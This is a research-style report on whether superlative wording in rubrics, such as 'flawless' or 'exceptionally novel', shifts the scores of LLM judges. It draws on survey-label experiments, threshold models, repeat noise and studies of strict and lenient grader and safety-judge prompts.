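# Whether superlative rubric wording such as "flawless" or "exceptionally novel" biases the scores of automated judges

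## How automated judges use rubrics, and what would count as bias

An automated judge is a language model that scores or classifies a piece of work, such as a student's essay, a research paper or another model's answer. It usually works from a rubric, a written set of criteria that often describes what each score means. Many rubrics describe the top score in superlative wording, which names an extreme or leaves no room for exceptions, such as "flawless", "perfect" or "exceptionally novel". Such wording may well make top scores rarer, which is often what the rubric's author wants. Whether it also distorts the scores depends on what counts as distortion.

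Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes their purpose there as turning an implicit sense of quality into explicit criteria that different evaluators can apply in the same way. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, while an analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each dimension, such as argument or style. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no question, so the judge decides whether the criterion is met rather than to what degree.

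### What a judge receives and returns

An automated judge receives everything specific to the task as text. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models for European languages, prints a typical judging prompt in full. It contains the instruction given to the model under test, the model's response, a rubric, and the lowest and highest permitted scores. The judge must write feedback and then give a whole number. In the rubric for the fluency of translations, a 5 requires text that is "flawless, perfectly natural" and indistinguishable from a native speaker's, while a 4 allows "only minor errors that do not affect comprehension". The judge has only these descriptions and what it learned in training to decide between a 4 and a 5.

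In pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single piece of work with a whole number on a scale. A yes/no verdict is coarser. The Salamandra team used 0/1 rubrics for criteria such as mathematical correctness, partly because five levels were too fine for even expert humans to score some criteria accurately.

The remaining format is the pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools in England and Wales, has human and AI judges pick the better of two pieces of writing without marking either against a rubric, then turns the choices into a rank order and scaled scores. This format needs no superlatives because it has no levels to describe. But a pairwise choice does not show whether either piece is good, so superlative level descriptions still matter where judges must give calibrated absolute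 scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' mathematics, points out that rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling all depend on such scores.

Judges' scores decide rankings on public benchmarks, and developers also train models on them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that one and the same rubric score can serve as an evaluation metric and as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. The judge returns true or false on each criterion $k$, which carries a weight $w_k$, and the reward is

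$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}, \qquad z_k = 1 \text{ if true, } 0 \text{ if false.}$$

Suppose a judge marks three criteria as met or unmet, with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the criterion with weight 5 is "the argument is flawless". A response with one small slip in its argument then loses half the reward. If the judge scored each criterion on a five-point scale, the same slip would lower that criterion's score only from 5 to 4.

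Schools and conferences use language models for similar work. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give feedback on essays. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference in which a language model produced all its reviews of papers in less than 24 hours.

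### An essay with one typing error

On a scale from 1 to 5, an essay that is excellent except for a single typing error deserves a 5 if the top level reads "excellent, with at most minor faults", but a 4 if it reads "flawless". This is a threshold shift, a change in how good work must be to earn a given score. A careful human marker would also give the lower mark under the "flawless" wording, and an automated judge that still gave a 5 would be making a mistake.

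Suppose the top level of the rubric changes from "has no errors" to "is flawless". If both phrases set the same standard, no essay's score should change. A judge that gives an essay a 5 under "has no errors" and a 4 under "is flawless" shows wording bias, a change in scores caused by phrasing that doesn't change the meaning of the standard. If the essay has a typing error, 4 is the correct score, so wording bias is not the same as inaccuracy and can even make a score more accurate.

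*RubricWorld* (2026), on methods for improving rubrics, represents a score on a scale of $K$ levels as $K-1$ yes/no decisions, one at each boundary between neighbouring levels. On a 1 to 5 scale, the decisions are "above 1?", "above 2?", "above 3?" and "above 4?", and a score of 5 means yes to all four. Rewriting only the description of the top level changes the meaning of only the last decision. If adding "flawless" to that description also moves mediocre essays from 3 to 2, the word has made the judge harsher in general, which the new wording does not justify.

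*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) turns the same distinction into a formal test. The judges read a record of what an AI agent did, together with a written safety policy, and return "safe" or "unsafe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts, but switching from a strict policy to a lenient one should change them in proportion to the difference, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Both requirements are necessary because a judge that ignored the policy would meet the first and fail only the second. One of the paper's strict-to-lenient contrasts, "any violation" against "clear and significant violations", is similar in form to "flawless" against "at most minor faults".

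The weak point of any such test is the claim that two phrasings mean the same thing. Weng and colleagues have three annotators certify each pair on six points, including the scope of the rule, its exceptions and its implied threshold. "Has no errors" and "is flawless" might fail that check, because an essay without errors can still have a dull opening, which some readers would call a flaw. The two phrases mean the same thing in a rubric for spelling but may not in a rubric for the whole essay. If they differ, part of any fall in scores comes from a shift in the threshold. Plainer pairs carry the same risk. In *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for judges' sensitivity to rewording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) pair a question asking whether a statement is "factually correct" with one asking whether it is "accurate". They acknowledge that treating the two as synonyms is an assumption, and that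 the implicit threshold may differ between phrasings.

Bias is harder to identify with "exceptionally novel" than with "flawless". A typing error is enough to show that a paper isn't flawless, but no feature of a paper settles whether its idea is exceptionally novel or merely novel. Suppose a judge gives the top score to 30% of papers when the top level requires a "novel" idea and to 5% when it requires an "exceptionally novel" one. The share should fall, but the wording doesn't determine whether it should fall to 5%, 10% or 15%. A judge could therefore overreact to the adverb by a wide margin and still appear to be applying a stricter standard correctly.

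One can still check whether the lower boundaries stayed the same, and whether experts who apply the same words to the same papers arrive at a similar share, though experts will disagree about many of the papers. Weng and colleagues accept that some instability may be legitimate where informed people disagree, and they count a flip as a plain failure only if the case is clear and the rewrite is equivalent. Clear cases are probably rare for novelty near the top of the scale.

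### The ways scores can move

Suppose a judge scores 100 essays under the lenient top level. Ten are faultless and 20 are excellent with minor faults, so these 30 get a 5. The other 70 get a 4 or less. If the top level is changed to "flawless" and the judge applies it correctly, the 20 essays with minor faults drop to 4. The top-score rate, the share of items with the highest score, falls from 30% to 10%, while the average falls by only 0.2 points. The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when the instruction changes, is 20%. No pair of essays swaps places, but the ranking still changes because the 20 essays that tied with the faultless ones now tie with those that already had a 4.

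In a different case, ten essays might rise by a point under the new wording while ten others fall by a point. The flip rate is again 20%, but the average has not changed, so no single figure shows the full effect of a word.

A judge's average score can easily shift without changing how well its ranking of essays agrees with the human ranking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 automated judges marked 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points too high and the harshest 189 points too low, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between .47 and .56. Subtracting 100 points from every score a judge gives leaves its correlation unchanged, so if "flawless" made a judge uniformly harsher, a validation study that reported only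 correlations would miss it. Such a shift can still change who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed under one of the harsh judges.

Automated judges are not consistently harsher or more lenient than humans either. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were harsher than the human markers, whereas Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tended to be more lenient. Isolating the effect of a word requires comparing the scores that the same judge gives the same work under two wordings.

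Judges can also spread scores out or compress them. Compressed scores occupy a narrower part of the scale than the quality of the work warrants. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact, because human scores also contain errors, and some essays with the highest human scores were scored too generously. Sunkavalli therefore took English essays with two independent human scores each, sorted them by one score and compared the judges with the other. Compression remained in two of four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in one. Where compression is real, adding a constant to every score will not correct it. A superlative that stops judges from using the top level could also compress scores, because the best work would then score closer to work that is merely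 good.

Agreement with human graders is a fair test of whether a new wording helps or harms only if the humans marked to the same standard as the judge. If the humans worked from "at most minor faults" and the judge works from "flawless", they will disagree about an essay whose only fault is a typing error, even though each has applied its own standard correctly.

### Repeat noise

An automated judge can also give different verdicts on identical input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two judges 50 times on each of 29 pairwise comparisons. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. About three in ten questions produced no deviation, while one reached 56%. These judges ran at the default temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, set the temperature to zero and fixed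 the model version, but still found disagreement rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge, concentrated on close calls. Both papers call this a flip rate. This report calls it repeat noise to distinguish it from flips that follow a change of wording.

Repeat noise inflates any naive count of the flips that a new wording causes. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows by how much on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the default instructions unchanged altered the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. When Yorke replaced the judging criteria with a set that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default. That looks like a large effect of the instructions, but the new criteria also disagreed with themselves, on 19.3% of prompts. The correction is a subtraction:

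$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flips between wordings} - \text{flips between identical repeats}$$

Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates as the baseline leaves 6.7 percentage points. Yorke changed a whole set of criteria at once, so this figure illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence about any single word. The example does show why both wordings need a repeat run. Another of Yorke's setups, which asked for the verdict without reasoning, gave different verdicts when repeated on only 5.6% of prompts, so a baseline measured in one setup can't be used for another.

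This noise affects averages much less. Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the overall score stayed within about a point across all three runs. Changes should cancel in a similar way in top-score rates, so it is easier to tell whether "flawless" makes 5s rarer than to tell which essays lose their 5 because of it. For verdicts on single items, Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

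Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement on identical repeats can make a very noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Through a direct connection, its scores matched on 99.8% of identical repeats and on 79.2% of items across two wordings, a drop of 20.6 points. When the same model worked through the items in batches inside an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. The second drop was smaller because agreement on identical repeats was already low, not because the judge was steadier. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result where agreement on identical repeats is below 90%.

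A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. If a judge treats "is flawless" as stricter than "has no errors" in the same way on every run, it has no repeat noise but is still biased by the wording.

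## Why a strong word might move a score: theory and experiments with human raters

Survey researchers were studying strong words on rating scales decades before people used language models to grade essays. Their work suggests several ways a word such as "flawless" could change a score, some of which would raise it and others lower it.

### A cut-off on perceived quality

In the threshold model, a rater forms an impression of how good a piece of work is and gives the top score if this perceived quality exceeds a cut-off. A more extreme label raises the cut-off. If perceived quality $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top-score rate at a cut-off $c$ is

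$$P(x > c) = 1 - \Phi(c),$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of items at or below $c$. Suppose the label "excellent" puts the cut-off 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Then 21.2% of items get a 5. If "flawless" raises the cut-off to 1.8, only 3.6% do. The 17.6% of items between the two cut-offs lose their 5, and if they all fall to 4, the average score drops by 0.18 points. Every other item keeps its score.

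The effect of a given rise depends on where the cut-off starts. Moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the top-score rate by 2.8 percentage points, from 21.2% to 18.4%. Moving it from 1.8 to 1.9 lowers the rate by only 0.7 points. So where top scores are already rare, a word can make raters stricter but barely change the top-score rate.

Studies in which people rate words on their own give a rough idea of how far a particular word raises the cut-off. Cliff (1959) found that adverbs act as multipliers on the adjectives they modify, with "extremely" stronger than "very" and "very" stronger than "decidedly". "Exceptionally" seems to belong near the top of that list. Friedman and Amoo (1999), in *Rating the Rating Scales*, cite a 1968 study by Myers and Warner in which housewives placed adjectives on a 21-point scale. "Extremely poor" averaged 2.08 and "exceptionally poor" 2.52, so "exceptionally"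 was slightly weaker.

People rate words of high praise similarly. When the polling firm YouGov asked Britons to score adjectives from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), "perfect" averaged 9.16, "outstanding" 9.11 and "excellent" 8.95, while "good" averaged 6.92. In YouGov's American version, "perfect" averaged 8.75 and "excellent" 8.67. People evidently use "perfect" loosely to mean very good, as well as in its literal sense. If "perfect" replaces "excellent" in a rubric, a rater who reads it loosely has little reason to raise the cut-off for the top score, while one who reads it literally must withhold that score over a single typing error. "Flawless" can also be read both ways, so the threshold model predicts fewer top scores but not how many fewer.

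### Familiar labels and suggestive ones

*The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, by Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner, contrasts two hypotheses. The intensity hypothesis, which is based on the threshold model, is that people choose the end of a scale less often when its label is more intense. The familiarity hypothesis is that they choose it more often when its label is common in everyday language. People process familiar word combinations such as "strong tea" faster than grammatical but unfamiliar ones such as "powerful tea", and earlier research had linked easy processing to judging statements true and to feeling confident in a judgement. A familiar label might therefore attract answers regardless of its intensity.

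Naming a quality may also suggest that it is present. Friedman and Amoo describe a study by Sterngold, Warland and Herrmann (1994) of questions that begin "How concerned are you about...?", which presuppose that people are concerned. Significantly fewer respondents reported concern when the researchers first asked whether they were concerned at all. A rubric that mentions exceptional novelty could similarly lead a rater to expect some and find it. The suggestion is probably weaker in a rubric, where "exceptionally novel" is one of several levels and the question doesn't presuppose it. A yes/no criterion is more susceptible, because acquiescence, the tendency to agree, would also push raters toward "yes".

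The table below compares the three accounts on specific changes to the rubric's top level. Its familiarity column is based on ordinary usage, not on counts of how often each phrase occurs.

| Change to the top level | Threshold model | Familiarity | Naming suggests presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" to "flawless" | fewer top scores | fewer, since "excellent" is the commoner word | more |
| "largely free of defects" to "flawless" | fewer | more | more |
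| "novel" to "exceptionally novel" | fewer | fewer | more |
| "exceptionally novel" to "completely new" | fewer or no change | more | no clear change |

Adding "exceptionally" to "novel" makes the label both stronger and less idiomatic, so either change could explain a fall in top scores. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a pair in which the stronger phrase is also the more common one, such as "flawless" compared with "largely free of defects". The suggestion account is also less certain for "flawless" than the table implies, because the word names a merit but also brings flaws to mind, and a rater who looks for flaws will usually find some.

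### Swapping one adverb for another

The experiments closest to changing a single superlative altered only the adverb in the labels at the ends of a scale, and they found very little effect.

In October 2019, MeasuringU, a user-experience research firm, asked 213 people in the United States to rate their satisfaction with retailers twice in the same survey. One scale ran from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" and the other from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", in random order with unrelated questions in between. Of the 520 pairs of ratings, 92.3% were identical. Under "extremely", 16 ratings fell from 5 to 4 and 9 rose from 4 to 5, so the share of 5s was 1.4 percentage points lower. The threshold model predicts a drop, but a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. If between a fifth and four fifths of ratings were 5s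 under "very", a drop of 1.4 points corresponds in the model to a rise in the cut-off of only about 0.04 standard deviations.

Political surveys have also compared "very" with "extremely". The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, traditionally labelled the ends of its ideology scale "extremely liberal" and "extremely conservative". Few people chose these endpoints, and researchers suspected that the word "extremely" put respondents off. *Comparisons of Liberal-Conservative Items in the ANES 1989 Pilot Study* (Knight, 1990) reports a telephone test of the two words. Interviewers asked people to place themselves on an imaginary ruler from 1 to 7, with both ends labelled "very" for half of them and "extremely" for the other half. In the first wave, 13.5% of the "extremely" group chose an endpoint, against 9.6% of the "very" group, the opposite of what the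 intensity hypothesis predicts. In the second wave, 8.9% of the "extremely" group and 15.5% of the "very" group did so. The distribution of answers did not differ significantly between the groups in either wave.

Knight concluded that the two labels were interchangeable, but the groups were too small to establish that. Each had between 84 and 104 valid answers, so the difference between two endpoint shares has a standard error of four to five percentage points. Even if "extremely" had halved the endpoint share from 12% to 6%, a test of this size would usually have missed it. People's answers also varied over time, with only 45% giving exactly the same number in both waves, which were about two months apart.

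A larger Swedish experiment came closer to ruling out a big effect. Cassel and Lundmark (2024), in *Reporting left-right ideology with different verbally labeled end-points*, analysed the answers of 1,322 people who placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. Some saw the ends labelled "left" and "right", while others saw "far to the left" and "far to the right". Neither the distributions nor the averages differed significantly between the two groups. Both groups answered about equally fast, and their answers predicted education, income and party choice equally well.

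The exception was voters for the Left Party and for the Moderate Party, which is on the right. They placed themselves about 0.4 points nearer the middle under the "far to the" labels. Cassel and Lundmark found this by checking each party separately, which can produce differences at the levels they report (p = .02 and .04) by chance. When they grouped people by their vote in the 2019 European election instead, only the Moderate voters still differed significantly. The pattern does make sense, though, because a change at the ends of a scale should matter most to people near the ends, and an average over everyone dilutes it. Similarly, if "flawless" affects only excellent essays, its effect will look small in a sample of mostly mediocre ones.

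Moderate voters averaged about 7.6 on the 11-point scale under the plain labels, well short of the top, so a shift of 0.4 probably involved more than the boundary just below the top score. Menold and Bogner (2016) suggest a reason in *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires*, survey guidelines from the German institute GESIS. They cite Parducci's theory that answers depend partly on the range set by a scale's two ends. In this theory, moving the ends outwards stretches the whole scale, so people with views between them choose a less extreme number for the same opinion. A rubric that describes every level leaves less room for this stretching than one that describes only the lowest and highest scores.

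### Intensity against familiarity

Adding an adverb to a plain label can have a clearer effect than swapping one adverb for another. Wyatt and Meyers (1987) compared five-point scales that ended in "agree" and "disagree" with scales that ended in "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". According to a summary by Weijters and colleagues, answers spread more evenly over the five points under the plain labels and gathered on the intermediate points under the strong ones. The threshold model predicts this pattern, and the change in labels resembles changing "novel" to "exceptionally novel". Lam and Stevens (1994) later found that the effect depended on how strongly people felt about the issue and how strongly the statements were worded.

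In these comparisons, the weaker label may also have been the more natural one. Weijters and colleagues designed their experiments to separate intensity from familiarity. In a pilot study, Dutch speakers rated six ways of expressing agreement. "Volledig eens" (completely agree) scored 9.56 out of 10 for intensity and 8.59 for familiarity, while "sterk eens" (strongly agree), which is not idiomatic Dutch, scored 7.89 and 3.62. A Google search restricted to Dutch pages in Belgium found 110,000 uses of the first phrase and 510 of the second. In a timed task, people took an average of 673 milliseconds to classify "volledig eens" as an endpoint label and 1,012 milliseconds to classify "sterk eens" as one. "Volledig eens" was both stronger and more familiar, so the two hypotheses predicted opposite results.

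Weijters and colleagues then gave 218 people 16 unrelated statements, such as "I often give compliments to others", and randomly assigned each person to one of the two labels. The group with "completely", the more intense label, chose an endpoint for 4.4 of the 16 statements on average, about 40% more than the 3.1 in the group with "strongly". This counts strongly against intensity as the whole explanation, at least for expressions of agreement. Intensity may still have an effect, because familiarity could have had a stronger one in the opposite direction.

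A second study, with 982 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and France, used six endpoint labels in English and six in French. Across the 30 combinations of label and region, familiarity predicted endpoint answers and intensity did not, but familiarity explained only 14% of the variation. Individual labels often did not fit this pattern. Americans and English-speaking Canadians both found "completely agree" more familiar than "strongly agree". Americans chose endpoints more often under "completely agree" (3.70 times out of 16, against 2.12), as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but English-speaking Canadians chose them less often (2.16 against 2.78). With roughly 33 people per combination, many such reversals could be due to chance.

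The third study used an existing survey of 13,520 people in 17 European regions. The familiarity of the endpoint labels, measured by search hits, accounted for 46% of the variation in endpoint use. However, the labels varied by language and were not randomly assigned, so national habits of answering may explain part of the relationship. For example, the Romanian and British endpoint labels were about equally rare compared with their plain forms, but Romanians gave about 75 endpoint answers for every 100 on the neighbouring steps, while Britons gave about 44.

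Weijters and colleagues accept that intensity probably matters in some settings. They cite de Langhe and colleagues (2011), who studied people rating their emotions in a second language. Emotional words feel weaker in a foreign language, and those people chose more extreme ratings, as the intensity hypothesis predicts. Ratings of work may resemble ratings of emotion more than agreement with statements. Many people tick the stock phrase "completely agree" without weighing the adverb, whereas a marker who reads "flawless" can check the essay against that word.

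### Changing more than an adverb

Wording has a larger effect when it substantially changes the meaning. More than a decade before its satisfaction study, MeasuringU rewrote the statements in a standard website usability questionnaire but kept the answer options the same. "I think that I would like to use this website frequently" became "I think that this is one of my all-time favorite websites". People disagreed with the extreme versions far more, and questionnaire scores changed by about 25%. The rewrite resembles a change from "the argument is sound" to "the argument is flawless" in a yes/no rubric, because the extreme claim is part of the statement the rater must accept or reject. The new wording also set a clearly different standard, since people can visit a website often without counting it among their favourites.

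Stronger adjectives at the ends of a scale also affect ratings. Friedman and Amoo report that Pollack, Friedman and Presby (1990) got different results from a scale running from "superior" to "terrible" than from one running from "very good" to "very bad". Respondents seemed reluctant to choose the extreme words.

The largest experiment took place in an online labour market, where clients rate the freelancers they hire. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a 90-day trial that added one question to the feedback form. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5 with no labels. Others answered the same question by choosing among "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!". Further groups compared the freelancer with others they had hired, where the top answer was "Best Freelancer I've Hired", or with their expectations,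 where it was "Beyond what I could have expected". On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, while no verbal scale had more than 35.8% of its ratings at the top.

The trial assigned clients at random, so freelancer quality should have been about the same in every group. Under the threshold model, a top-score rate of 80.6% puts the cut-off 0.86 standard deviations below the mean, and a rate of 35.8% puts it 0.36 above. The verbal scales therefore raised the cut-off by at least 1.2 standard deviations, about thirty times the shift in MeasuringU's comparison of "very" and "extremely".

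Part of that rise comes from the milder positive labels that the verbal scales also offered, rather than from the superlatives. A client who thought a freelancer was great could choose "Great", while on the numeric scale anything below 5 looked like a complaint. To isolate the superlative's effect, the platform would have had to keep the other five labels and replace only "Best possible freelancer!" with something like "Excellent".

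The lower ratings were also more informative. Clients were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire a freelancer they had called the best they had hired or put at the top of that comparison scale, compared with 1.18 times for a freelancer they had given a numeric 5. Top scores can therefore be a better signal of quality when raters give fewer of them. The effect did not wear off during the trial, although clients who gave many ratings slowly became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings.

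Teachers reacted similarly to scales with more favourable than unfavourable labels. Kuhlemeier, Hemker and van den Bergh (2013), in *Impact of Verbal Scale Labels on the Elevation and Spread*, had 55 Dutch teachers rate 652 candidates in a simulated national exam. Those scales produced the lowest ratings and separated the candidates best, the opposite of score compression. How descriptive the labels were mattered less. Of the human experiments, this one is most like an automated judge's task, but it tested the balance of labels across the scale, not the strength of the top label.

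The usual labels may make raters more generous. Performance ratings tend to cluster at the high end, and French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, traced part of this to labels that were more negative than their designers believed. Labels that describe the lower part of the scale too harshly for the work raters actually see push ratings upwards. Labels based on the range of real performance changed both the average ratings and the shape of the distribution.

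### A label's position and its neighbours

The small effects of changing an adverb have another possible explanation. A rater may treat the highest option simply as the highest option and pay little attention to its wording. In *Determinants of Scale Response*, Wildt and Mazis (1978) tested the meaning of adjective labels against their location between the ends of the scale, and found that both influenced answers. They also estimated a parameter for how the two mix. In the threshold model, such a mixture could take the form

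$$c = \lambda\, c_{\text{label}} + (1 - \lambda)\, c_{\text{position}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight a rater gives to the words. Take the earlier example, in which "flawless" calls for a cut-off of 1.8 while the habit of giving a 5 to good work holds it at 0.8. A rater who weights the two equally ends up at 1.3 and gives the top score to 9.7% of items, neither the original 21.2% nor the 3.6% that the new label demands.

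Friedman, Wilamowsky and Friedman (1981) tested whether a label's wording or its position on the scale has more influence on ratings. They compared three five-step scales, which ran from "very good" to "very poor", from "good" to "awful" and from "excellent" to "poor". If only position mattered, all three should have given the same averages. According to Friedman and Amoo, the wording mattered more than the position.

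The numbers printed beside a label can change how people interpret it. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but when it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers. People apparently took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it stood beside 0, and outright failure when it stood beside −5. The share choosing "extremely successful" was 3% on one scale and 4% on the other. The descriptions of other levels in a rubric could similarly affect how raters interpret "flawless". If level 4 reads "only minor errors", "flawless" at level 5 must mean no errors, whereas if level 4 reads "good", a rater has more freedom to take "flawless" as warm praise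 for excellent work.

### From survey respondents to language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they have probably absorbed that "extremely" is stronger than "very", and that people often call things perfect that aren't. Both the intensity hypothesis and the loose reading of superlatives could therefore plausibly apply to automated judges. Which reading prevails may depend on the model's training. Training that rewards exact compliance with instructions could favour a literal reading of "flawless" and so cause a larger fall in top scores than human raters show.

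If familiarity affects automated judges, it should affect verdicts in words more than verdicts in numbers. The frequency of a phrase on the web is close to its frequency in a model's training data, and a common phrase is easier for a language model to produce. That could matter when a judge must write out "exceptionally novel" as its verdict. But while the survey respondents chose the label itself, most automated judges read the label in the prompt and return a number. It is much less clear why the label's familiarity should matter when the judge writes "5".

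Some of the human effects probably depend on motives that a model lacks. Garg and Johari attribute the fall in top ratings to clients' discomfort with being dishonest. In their account, a client can comfortably give mediocre work five stars, because five stars has come to mean "acceptable", but can't comfortably call the same freelancer the best possible. Social pressure from the freelancer seems a less likely cause, since telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made no detectable difference. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this discomfort, but it may have learned to give generous star ratings from the reviews in its training data. A demanding description of the top score could then counteract that tendency even without the discomfort.

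The political surveys transfer least well to automated judges. Calling oneself "extremely conservative" is a statement about identity, and a person may avoid it for reasons unrelated to where the cut-off lies. An automated judge that grades an essay is describing someone else's work, and it receives the essay as input.

Automated judges are also much easier to test than people. A person who answers two versions of a question in one survey may remember the first answer, but a judge can score each version in a separate run, with no memory of the other unless someone supplies it. Sample size, the main weakness of the human experiments on adverbs, is less of an obstacle. If a judge's ratings moved in and out of the top score as often as those of MeasuringU's participants, an experimenter would need about 2,000 independent items, each scored under both wordings, for an 80% chance of detecting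 a net loss of 1.4 points.

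## Experiments that make the standard stricter or more lenient

A direct test of superlative wording would have one judge score the same essays with two rubrics that differ only in whether the top level description uses "flawless" or a milder word such as "excellent". Searches turned up no such experiment, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that change an adjective describing the judge or rewrite a whole set of instructions to be stricter or more lenient.

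### One adjective in a grader's instructions

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models grade a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two humans had marked every exam out of 35 points, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Each model received the question, the rubric, a reference solution, the student's code and a short statement of what kind of grader to be. The default statement was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant."

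In one control, the researchers changed one adjective in that sentence to "harsh" for five open-weights models. The models' average error against the human marks rose by between 0.03 and 0.76 points out of 35. This is the closest available test to a one-word swap, and it made almost no difference to the error. But average error can miss a shift in scores, because a model that was slightly too generous can become slightly too harsh without its error changing.

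A longer preamble changed the scores drastically. It described the model as a "HARSH teaching assistant" that must award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any faulty task, and it included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weights models had an average error of 8 points or more. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly every student zero.

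Habibullah and colleagues traced the larger errors to the two rules about credit. Keeping both rules but changing the headword from "STRICT" to "RIGOROUS" to "FAIR" changed the average error by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, in no consistent direction. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a larger error as a "FAIR" grader (18.55) than as a "STRICT" one (16.41). Preambles that asked for rigour or exactness without the two rules also did little to increase most models' errors. GLM-4-32B's error was 2.85 points by default, 2.74 under the "rigorous" preamble and 3.72 under the "exacting" one, but 9.66 under the strict one.

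The rule against partial credit by itself made two of three models stop grading. In some cases a model's explanation contradicted its score. Both human graders gave one student's answer 12 out of 12, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's written breakdown credited parts of it worth 10 points, but the model returned a score of 0.

In a level description, "flawless" works more like the rule on partial credit than like the adjective "harsh", because it states when the judge must withhold a score. The tiny effect of "harsh" is therefore a poor reason to expect the same from "flawless". The partial-credit rule contains an absolute word, "never", but it also contradicted a rubric that awarded partial credit. The researchers did not try a milder version such as "rarely give partial credit", so the collapse may have come from the contradiction rather than the strength of "never".

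Commercial models reacted more moderately. For Google's Flash-Lite, the paper gives the direction of the errors as well as their size. By default, its marks were 1.8 points out of 35 below the human average. The strict preamble lowered them by about 3.7 points, to 5.4 below the human average, and a lenient one raised them by about 5.8, to 4.0 above it.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the strict preamble reduced the error of seven of the 17 open-weights models, because they had been marking too generously. The same instruction can make a judge more accurate on one exam and less accurate on another, so a change in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether scores rose or fell.

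### Strict and lenient safety policies

Weng and colleagues ran the largest test of a deliberate change in strictness, using judges that rule on the safety of AI agents. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of a policy, both covering the same six kinds of violation, such as facilitating fraud or sharing a user's data without authorisation. The strict version uses phrases like "must not", "any" and "no exceptions", while the lenient version uses "should avoid", "clearly and significantly" and "where reasonable". Each judge assessed the same 200 records under both versions.

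Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 flips across five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". The share of records that a judge called unsafe therefore fell by 32 to 71 percentage points.

The judges clearly followed the policy in the intended direction, but it is less clear that the absolute words caused the shift, because the two policies also differ in what a judge should do when uncertain. The strict policy tells a judge in doubt to return "unsafe", while the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. The individual clauses also set different conditions. Under the strict policy, sharing data is unsafe "unless the user has explicitly authorized that exact recipient". Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe if the agent has "clear evidence that the user did not authorize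 the recipient" or if the disclosure does significant harm. If a record contains nothing about authorisation, sharing the data is therefore unsafe under the strict clause but usually not under the lenient one. This is like changing "excellent" to "flawless" in an essay rubric and also adding "if in doubt, give the lower score".

In a separate test that came closer to isolating the strength of a phrase, Weng and colleagues weakened "must not" to "should avoid" in their standard policy. The share of verdicts that changed, beyond repeat noise, ranged from −2.5% to 6.1%, a small fraction of the effect of the full strict-to-lenient switch. Among the four smaller judges, the effect was statistically clear only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The measure counts flips in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the weaker phrase made the judges more lenient.

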